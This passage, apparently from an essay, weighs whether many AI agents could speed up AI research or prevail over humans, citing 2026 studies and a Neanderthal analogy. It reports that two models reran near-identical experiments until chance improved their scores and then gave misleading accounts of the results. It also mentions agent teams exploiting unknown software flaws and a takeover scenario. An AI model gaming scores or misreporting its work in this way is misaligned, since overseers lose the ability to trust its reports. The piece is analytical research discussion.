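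Extra copies of an AI help less when success is hard to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for speed, and Claude Fable 5's did not help at all.

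Both models also repeated almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then gave misleading accounts of the results. More copies would make this worse, because if a useless method's score varies slightly between runs, the best of 10,000 runs will look more impressive than the best of ten. Working out which results are real then takes judgement. Owen and Bye did not test a large team, so their result is direct evidence about the ability of each agent but only indirect evidence about what many could do.

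In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues against relying on numbers in general, because running more agents in parallel mostly makes work faster and the gains on harder problems shrink quickly. At OpenAI, for example, tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship continued, a thousandfold increase in tokens would only double the number of experiments. The relationship may not continue, since experiments also depend on chips and researchers' time, and Naam accepts that there is little data on large groups of agents.

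Other findings are more favourable to teams. *Aligning AI Teams* cites earlier work in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's assessment of the AI company Anthropic. METR, which tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research, and saw no strong diminishing returns. The assessment weakens the case for an early limit on progress, but it does not directly contradict Naam's view of numbers, because better models contributed to the speed-up as well as more copies.

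Karnofsky assumed human-level ability to show that numbers alone might be enough, much as the neutral models of Neanderthal replacement assume no difference in fitness. In practice, the number of AI agents and their ability are rising together. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast improvement in the skills needed for AI research and finds those skills increasingly hard to measure. By the time there is one agent for every person, the agents will probably be considerably more capable than those of 2026. If they did prevail over humans, separating the effect of their numbers from that of their ability would be as difficult as it is for modern humans' replacement of Neanderthals.
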